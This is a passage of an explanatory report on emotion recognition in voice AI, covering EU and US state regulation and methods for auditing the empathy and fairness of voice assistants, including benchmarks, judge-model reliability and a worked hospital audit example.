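The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 5*. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring. An employee may agree to mood tracking because they are afraid to refuse, and the ban has no exception for consent.

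Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk. The 2026 amendments delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, while the ban and the duty to inform people already apply:

| Rule for emotion recognition | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements, such as risk management and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

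One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. Systems already on the market in December 2027 will be exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore gain by launching an emotion-reading product early. The length of the exemption would depend on which model updates count as significant changes.

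Regulators have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action a year after the bans took effect.

The duty to inform falls on the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July require the deployer to inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first interaction. The deployer can do this aloud, which suits a voice assistant. The same duty covers systems that sort people by age or gender, even if those systems are not high-risk.

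Informing people protects them less than asking for their consent. If the older man hears "This service estimates emotions from your voice" and can't turn the feature off, he can only carry on or hang up. The AI Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the system reads emotions, although data protection law may. The European Commission also stresses that giving notice does not make the use lawful.

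### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

Two American states regulate the relationship between a user and a chatbot more than the analysis of the user's voice. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, covers AI companions that simulate a sustained human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours as it continues. They must also have a procedure for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service.

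California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the minor every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue, whereas New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

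As enacted, neither law requires consent before a companion infers emotion from a voice, or limits how long a company keeps the result. New York's definition of an AI companion lists emotion recognition, including from audio, only as one technology such a product might use. California exempts stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. An empathetic smart speaker that remembers the older man's illness could fall outside that exemption.

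The three-hour reminders also do little about habits that build up over weeks. The man could talk to his companion for half an hour every night and become dependent on it without ever getting a reminder. The crisis procedures are more useful, but they focus on suicide and self-harm. If he sobs without mentioning either, the laws give the operator little guidance on whether to respond.

### A call center that listens to both sides

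Suppose an insurance company in France uses a voice system to answer customer calls. The system softens its tone when a caller sounds distressed and transfers angry callers to an employee. It then monitors the rest of the call, scores the employee's mood and sends the scores to a manager.

The customer side is legal if the company meets its obligations. The Commission's draft gives almost the same case, including the transfer of angry callers to a human, as an example of high-risk emotion recognition. The company must already tell callers about the emotion recognition, for instance in the opening message. The high-risk requirements will follow in December 2027 unless the exemption for existing systems applies. The company should also decide what happens to the emotion labels. Softening the voice doesn't require keeping them after the call, and using a record of distress to set a customer's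 premium would be profiling.

The EU AI Act bans employers from scoring employees' moods from their voices, even if the employees are told about it or sign a consent form. A company might claim the medical or safety exception by saying it wants to prevent burnout. That would be difficult to defend, because the preamble limits the exception to systems marketed strictly for medical or safety reasons, and showing managers the scores on a dashboard isn't medical treatment. Renaming the score "attitude" wouldn't avoid the ban either, since the European Commission treats detecting an angry attitude from biometric data as emotion recognition.

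Deleting the dashboard may not be enough. If the system analyzes a single recording of both speakers, it will still process the employee's voice while looking for distress in the customer's. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* advises deployers to add safeguards to prevent their systems from detecting workers' emotions. The company could record the two sides on separate channels and send only the customer's to the emotion model, or stop the analysis when an employee picks up.

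A manager might then judge employees by how upset their customers sound. The system would no longer be inferring the employees' emotions, but the Act also treats AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. Judging employees this way would also be unfair, because an employee who handles claims after a death will hear more crying than one who handles lost luggage. If the system misreads some groups of customers more often than others, employees who serve those groups could be penalized for its mistakes.

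The companion chatbot laws in New York and California would probably not apply to this system, because both exempt software used only for customer service. Neither law would then restrict the company's analysis of customers' or employees' voices, but other state laws on privacy, call recording or employment might.

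## How to test whether a voice system's empathy is good and fair

A hospital considering a voice assistant needs to know whether the assistant's replies are caring and useful, and whether an older man gets replies as good as a young woman's. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring method, measure only the quality of the replies. Testing fairness means comparing the replies that different groups of speakers get. Both kinds of test need scorers, who may be unreliable.

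### Benchmarks for caring replies

*EchoMind*, released in October 2025, tests whether speech language models can use vocal cues when the words reveal little. GPT-4o wrote short lines for a user to say, and three researchers removed any that revealed the speaker's state, leaving 1,137 scripts. The recordings cover 39 vocal attributes, including sobs, whispers, an elderly voice and rain in the background. Most scripts come in three versions: one with the intended cue, one with a different cue and one in a neutral voice.

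The 12 models completed three levels of tasks. They first transcribed the words and answered multiple-choice questions about the voice. Next, they answered questions that required combining the words and the voice, such as what the speaker probably wanted. Finally, they replied freely. Because all three levels use the same recordings, a developer can check whether a poor reply resulted from mishearing the voice.

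In one item, which closely resembles the older man's sentence, a sad voice says "I got my test results back today", and the model picks the most empathetic of four replies. On items of this type, the models averaged 37.9 percent correct, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and the best, GPT-4o-Audio, scored 58.6 percent. The answer key is debatable because the "correct" reply is based on the assumption that the results were disappointing, and asking how the speaker did counts as wrong. If the speaker sounded sad for some other reason, asking would have been safer.

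The models handled words better than voices in their free replies. GPT-4o rated how well each reply took account of the vocal information on a scale of 1 to 5. The highest average was 3.42, for GPT-4o-Audio, whereas six models scored above 4 on fitting the context, which a model can often do from the words alone. When the team described the vocal cue in writing alongside the recording, three models' scores for using it rose by 0.8 to 1.1 points. Much of the shortfall therefore came from missing the cue or not treating it as relevant.

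*VocalBench-zh* (2025) scores wording and tone separately for 14 open models that speak Mandarin. Qwen3-Omni's wording suited the user's emotion in 98.8 percent of replies, but its tone did so in only 40.6 percent. GLM-4-Voice scored highest for tone, at 59.6 percent. The users in this test often state their feelings openly, so a model can choose suitable words without detecting emotion in their voices. A cascaded system's wording was suitable in 97.6 percent of replies, but its tone in only 41.1 percent.

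To score tone, the benchmark runs each reply through an emotion recognizer, which estimates how likely the voice is to be angry, sad, happy, surprised or neutral. Each of these tones has a suitability rating for the user's emotion:

Tone score = sum over the five tones of (probability × suitability)

A score of 3 or more counts as suitable. Suppose a sad tone rates 5 for a sad user, a neutral one 3 and a happy one 1. A reply that the recognizer classifies as 60 percent neutral, 30 percent sad and 10 percent happy scores 3.4 and passes. A reply classified as 85 percent neutral, 5 percent sad and 10 percent happy scores 2.9 and fails, although listeners might call both neutral.

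All 14 models had average tone scores between 2.9 and 3.2, so close to the cutoff that small differences in tone can produce large differences in pass rates. Kimi-Audio had the second-highest average tone score but the second-lowest pass rate. No model reached 60 percent, but that figure is a rough guide at best because no people rated the replies.

The models in both benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, before GPT-Live. A newer Chinese and English benchmark, *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), includes empathetic dialogue among its 1,001 samples. It has a model score the audio directly, so its results, too, will depend on how well that model processes audio.

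### How far to trust the scorers

In *EchoMind*, three people rated a sample of replies from three models, using the same scoring guide as the judge models. GPT-4o judged the use of vocal information, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged vocal empathy, meaning how well the reply's tone matched the speaker's state.

| Model | Vocal information, judge | Vocal information, people | Vocal empathy, judge | Vocal empathy, people |
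|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 3.06 | 3.81 | 3.27 | 3.73 |
| Step-Audio | 3.25 | 4.17 | 3.35 | 4.15 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.66 | 4.27 | 3.34 | 2.49 |

People rated two of the three models above 4 for using vocal information, so the finding that no model passed 4 holds only for the judge's scores. The disagreement about tone is more serious. The judge gave all three models almost the same score, while people rated GPT-4o-Audio far below the others because they found its voice formal and its replies too long. A developer who relied on the judge would have had no reason to change either. *AEQ-Bench* found a similar split, with people preferring the delivery of the Qwen-Omni models and the judge models rating GPT's higher.

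In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested whether 11 judge models use the voice at all. They voiced each of 189 lines in two emotions and wrote a suitable reply for each version. The judge received one recording and both replies, and had to choose the one that fit. A judge that ignores the voice will choose the same reply for both versions, so it will be right exactly half the time.

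Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 65.3 percent when the prompt told it to focus on emotion and 55.2 percent otherwise. GPT-4o and all the open models stayed within about five points of 50 percent. But when Gemini 3 Pro received both recordings and had to match them with the two replies, it was right 91 percent of the time. It can therefore detect the difference, but often doesn't use it when scoring one conversation at a time, which is how developers normally use a judge.

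To find where the judges failed, Miller and colleagues also asked each one to name the emotion and, separately, to pick the right reply from a written description of it. Gemini 3 Pro failed the ordinary task 26 percent of the time on items where it passed both checks. GPT-4o more often failed to recognize the emotion.

People also found these single lines hard, scoring a median of 63 percent. In a set of longer conversations, the user became frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply depended on which. People scored a median of 90 percent on these, while no judge exceeded 54.5 percent. A judge may therefore be least reliable in the long conversations that people use a companion for.

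Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged vocal empathy in *EchoMind*, scored 60.1 percent on the single lines with the reminder. This doesn't directly discredit its *EchoMind* ratings, because the scoring guide refers to a description of the speaker's state, so the judge may not have needed to detect that state by ear. It still had to assess the tone of the reply, which the August audit did not test.

Human ratings are not a perfect standard either. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), two raters judged whether the voice and the words conflicted in 180 acted recordings. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If each rater had found a conflict in half the recordings, a kappa of 0.46 would mean they agreed on 73% of all the recordings.

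Low agreement among human raters can also make a judge look better than it is. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) found that a judge's ratings of speech clarity correlated with people's at 0.08, while people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.01. The judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, but both correlations are close to zero. Anyone who reports that a judge is "as good as a human rater" should also report how well the human raters agreed.

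### How noisy scoring hides unfairness

Random scoring errors make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose that in 100 pairs of replies, the reply to the young woman is better than the reply to the older man in 70 and worse in 30. A judge that is right 65 percent of the time would prefer her reply in 70 × 0.65 + 30 × 0.35 = 56 pairs, so the real split of 70 to 30 would shrink to 56 to 44. A judge that guessed at random would split the pairs 50 to 50 on average, however unfair the system was.

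Automatic measures based on wording have the same problem. Those in *ER-EDF* (2026), a method for training empathetic speech models, matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more appropriate in roughly three-quarters of cases. That accuracy may be enough to show that one system is much better than another, but it would make a 70-to-30 split in people's judgments look like 60 to 40.

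A judge that hears the user can also add its own bias. If it scores comfort higher for women and advice higher for men, it will reward stereotyped replies. Auditors should therefore compare the judge's scores with human ratings separately for each group of speakers, because the scores may match well for young women's conversations and less well for older men's.

### Why a high average does not show even treatment

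A system can get a good average score on a benchmark while serving one group badly. Averaging across models can also hide gaps. *EchoMind* reports a minimal effect of gender, with vocal empathy averaging 2.65 across models for both male and female voices. But OpenS2S scored 0.29 points higher with female voices, and GPT-4o-Audio scored 0.16 points higher with male ones. These gaps may be due to chance, but an average over several models can't show that the one a person uses treats them fairly.

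Like ParaS2S, the benchmark rewards some conclusions that a fairness test might penalize. Nearly a third of its reasoning-level questions require the model to infer something about the speaker, often age or gender, and choose a matching recommendation, such as clothing or grooming tools.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests fairness more directly. A model hears two voices, such as a man's and a woman's, read the same description of qualifications, and has to say which speaker is more suitable for a job. Only the voices differ, so the model should prefer neither speaker. The team repeats each comparison with the speakers in the opposite order, because a model may favor whoever speaks first.

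The share of answers that prefer neither speaker is the Fair Rate. A second measure shows which way the other answers lean:

Net Bias Score = 100 × (stereotyped choices − counter-stereotyped choices) ÷ all answers

If a model makes 60 stereotyped choices and 10 counter-stereotyped ones in 100 answers, and stays neutral in the other 30, its score is +50. A score of zero can come from a model that is always neutral or from one that always picks someone at random, so readers need both the score and the share of neutral answers.

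The eight model versions in the test included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o-Audio and Qwen3-Omni. On English questions about competence, Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral in 53.2 percent of cases when the spoken words identified the groups, but in only 4.0 percent when the difference was in the sound. This was partly because the questions offered no neutral option. Adding one raised the average Fair Rate for differences in sound from 2.8 to 14.3 percent and lowered the average Net Bias Score from 14.5 to 8.9.

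One test compared calm voices with emotional ones. For the same recordings, Gemini 3 Pro's bias score was +35.8 when the question was in English and −41.4 when it was in Chinese. The model had a strong preference in each language, but a company that averaged the two scores would get −2.8 and might conclude that the model had no bias. An assistant for distressed people should not rate a speaker lower for sounding emotional.

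Auditors should keep any recording that people can understand, even if software mishears it. Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic clips that a transcription model misheard too often, so that mishearing could not explain the results. This filter removed 9.2 percent of the clips in African English and 6.8 percent of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4 to 5.3 percent for the Chinese accents. It suits an experiment on bias, but in a product audit it would remove some of the speakers the product serves worst.

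### Scripts, speakers and text controls

An audit of empathy can still use the fixed-script method, but it needs its own conversations because answering one person in distress is very different from choosing between two job candidates. Twenty lines might be enough for a start, with some that call for practical help ("They've changed my tablets and I'm not sure what to take") and others that call mainly for company ("The house is quiet today").

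Someone who reads a test line should be unable to guess the speaker's mood, age or gender from the words alone. Such lines can be hard to write. In *EchoMind*, one elderly speaker can't work out how to see missed calls on a new phone, so a model could guess the speaker's age from the words by relying on a stereotype about older people. For tests in a second language, local writers should write new lines with the same purpose, because a translated line may sound odd or carry more emotion than the original.

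Each group needs many speakers. The human recordings in *EchoMind* came from one man and one woman, and those in *VoxSafeBench*'s check on its synthetic speech came from three adults. The formula for the uncertainty of a group's average score shows how much the number of voices matters:

Standard error = √(variance between speakers ÷ number of speakers + variance between replies ÷ number of replies)

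Suppose scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.3 between speakers and 1.0 between replies to the same speaker. The standard error of the mean score is 0.21 for an audit of 1,000 replies divided evenly between 2 speakers, and 0.07 if the same number is divided among 25. The second audit costs about the same to score and is three times as precise.

The speakers should include people who hide distress as well as people who show it. Actors may perform sadness too clearly, so auditors could ask ordinary volunteers to recall a sad event from their lives, read the line and report how they felt. A smaller set of cloned voices can then help show which feature of a voice causes a difference.

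Text controls help testers find out why a reply is poor. The system answers each line as a transcript, as a recording, and as a recording with a written note such as "the speaker is distressed". If the reply to the transcript gives wrong medical information, the voice did not cause the error. If the note turns a poor reply into a good one, the system either missed the distress or failed to act on it. BASIS-Bench uses a similar design with labels for age and gender.

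A direct question, such as "How does this person feel?", can show whether a system failed to recognize a cue or recognized it but didn't use it in its reply. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni whether a speaker was a child, it was right for 90 percent of the children's voices. Yet it took the child into account in only 0.5 percent of its ordinary replies, so better recognition would not have helped.

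The results for anger were different. Gemini 3 Pro recognized it in 64.3 percent of recordings but took it into account in 16.3 percent of replies to angry people asking about dangerous tools. A written note raised the second figure only to 32 percent. The model seems not to treat anger as a reason to calm someone down before explaining how to use a sharp knife, so its developers would have to change how it responds to anger as well as how it recognizes it.

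### What to score and who should score it

An audit should score recognition, wording, tone and practical help separately, because in a single score a soothing voice could make up for missing advice. Raters can judge wording from the text and tone from the audio. To judge practical help, they need a checklist written beforehand by someone with the right expertise. A nurse, for example, might decide that a reply about changed tablets must tell the caller to check with a pharmacist.

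Some failures should count against a voice system however well it does otherwise. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes safety gates, which are requirements that a system must meet separately and can't offset with good results elsewhere. In his hypothetical case, missing one warning sign could block the release of an assistant that follows up Somali-speaking patients after surgery, even if it performed well on average. The proposal is untested, but the principle suits an empathy audit, where a kind reply to a man with chest pain should fail if it doesn't tell him to call an ambulance.

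The raters should come from the same culture as the system's intended users. Several should rate each reply, and the auditors should keep every rating as well as the average.

Raters also need to know whom the assistant was answering to judge whether the reply fits, but if they hear the caller, their own stereotypes may affect the score. If they don't, they may miss that the assistant used a singsong voice with an older woman. Auditors can use two panels to address both problems. One reads a neutral description of the caller's situation and feelings, with no mention of age or gender, and the other hears the whole call. If only the panel that hears the calls gives lower ratings to replies to older women, the auditors should listen to those calls to find out whether the replies are condescending or the raters are biased.

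### Comparing replies by best and worst

People use rating scales differently. One rater gives nearly everything a 4, while another saves 4 for exceptional replies. Best-worst scaling, which Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used in their accent study, avoids this problem because raters pick only the best and the worst reply. With four replies, these two choices determine the order in five of the six possible pairs. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, which leaves only the order of B and C unknown.

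The Plackett-Luce model turns many such choices into a score for each option. The probability that a rater picks an option as best is its score divided by the sum of the scores of all available options. To produce a full ranking, the model removes the winner and repeats the step with the rest.

Suppose replies to young women have a strength of 4, replies to young men 3, replies to older women 2 and replies to older men 1. The probability that a rater ranks them in exactly that order is:

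4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 13.3 percent

The order with the middle two reversed has a probability of 4/10 × 2/6 × 3/4 = 10 percent. A rater who names the reply to the young woman as best and the one to the older man as worst could have either order in mind, so the probability of those two choices is the sum for both orders, 23.3 percent. In a real audit the strengths are unknown, so software searches for the values that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

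Dividing each strength by the total gives scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where equal treatment would give 0.25 each. Read as strengths of this kind, the accent study's scores of 0.202 for US voices and 0.114 for Eastern European ones mean that a rater would prefer the reply to the US voice in about 64 percent of direct comparisons:

0.202 ÷ (0.202 + 0.114) ≈ 0.64

These scores are only relative. Four equally useless replies would get 0.25 each, and so would four excellent ones. Raters should therefore also mark each reply as acceptable or not.

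### An invented audit

A hospital wants to use a voice assistant for calls from patients who have just had test results. Before testing, it decides that at least 75 percent of replies to each group of callers must be suitable in wording, tone and practical help, and that the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval must also reach 75 percent. It names the groups in advance so that nobody can later leave out a group with poor results.

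The auditors recruit 30 speakers from each of four groups, and each speaker reads 20 lines in a distressed state, which gives 600 replies per group. The share of suitable replies has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across speakers, so the standard error for a group is 15 ÷ √30 = 2.7 points and the margin of error is about 5.4 points.

| Callers | Distress recognized | Suitable wording | Suitable tone | Useful help | Suitable in all three | 95% interval |
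|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 93% | 94% | 91% | 92% | 88% | 83–93% |
| Younger men | 92% | 95% | 93% | 94% | 90% | 85–95% |
| Older women | 93% | 94% | 92% | 95% | 90% | 85–95% |
| Older men | 71% | 78% | 76% | 93% | 70% | 65–75% |

The overall average of 84.5 percent easily passes, as do the averages for all men and all older callers, both 80 percent with a margin of about 4 points. A hospital that checked gender and age separately would approve the system. Only by checking them together would it find that older men get an unsuitable reply in 30 percent of calls, three times as often as older women.

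The separate scores show that older men get practical help as good as everyone else's, but the system often fails to recognize their distress, which probably explains why its wording and tone are worse for them. When the auditors add a note that the caller is distressed, the share of suitable replies to older men rises from 70 to 87 percent. The developer should therefore work on recognizing distress in older men's voices, since making the assistant warmer toward everyone would help them little. After the repair, the auditors should retest with new speakers and new lines, because the developer may have tuned the system to the old ones.

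A small audit makes this strict rule even harder to pass. With 30 speakers per group, a group's result would have to exceed 80.4 percent to clear the margin of error, so a system with a true rate of 80 percent for that group would fail slightly more than half the time. With 120, the margin would halve and the same system would pass about 95 percent of the time. The hospital may have to pay for a larger audit to avoid rejecting a good system. If it instead lowered the standard after seeing the results, the company could argue for whatever figure the older men's replies happened to reach.

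### When equal scores hide poor replies

Suppose the repair works, and local raters now find 90 percent of replies suitable for each group. The company then offers the assistant in a second country, where people who have had bad news often prefer having someone with them to being asked about their feelings. Raters there find only 55 percent of replies suitable for each group. The gap between groups is zero in both countries, so a test that measured only gaps would approve the system in both. A test that also required the 75 percent minimum would reject it in the second country.

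Mixing the raters could hide the problem. If 80 percent of raters in one country prefer a hopeful reply to one that acknowledges the pain, and 80 percent in the other prefer the reverse, the Plackett-Luce model would give the two replies equal strength when each country has the same number of raters. The auditors might conclude that the choice doesn't matter, even though most raters in each country favored one reply. They should fit the model separately for each country and then look for disagreement within each one.

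Equal averages can also hide very different experiences. If every reply to younger callers scores 3 out of 5, while half the replies to older callers score 5 and half score 1, both groups average 3, but older callers have an even chance of a terrible reply when they get their results. Auditors should report the share of very low scores for each group alongside its average.

### Following users for weeks

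Raters can't tell whether a reply did any good, and a patient may rate a call highly but still not phone the clinic. A week after the call, the hospital could ask patients whether they understood what to do next, did it, and told anyone close to them about the results.

Effects on loneliness and dependence take longer to appear. To measure them, the hospital could randomly assign willing patients to the empathetic assistant or a plainer version for two months, and record their loneliness, contact with other people and wish to keep using the assistant. The hospital should also follow up with patients who stop using the assistant, since those it annoyed or upset may be the first to quit.

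Such a trial has to be large. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI for two weeks changed people's loneliness by about 0.1 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, a trial needs about 1,570 people per version. To detect a difference of that size between the effects on men and women, it needs about four times as many, or 6,300 per version.

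Few hospitals could recruit that many patients, but several could use the same questions and combine their results. A single hospital can still look for large harms, but a small trial that finds no difference between groups doesn't prove that the assistant affects them equally.
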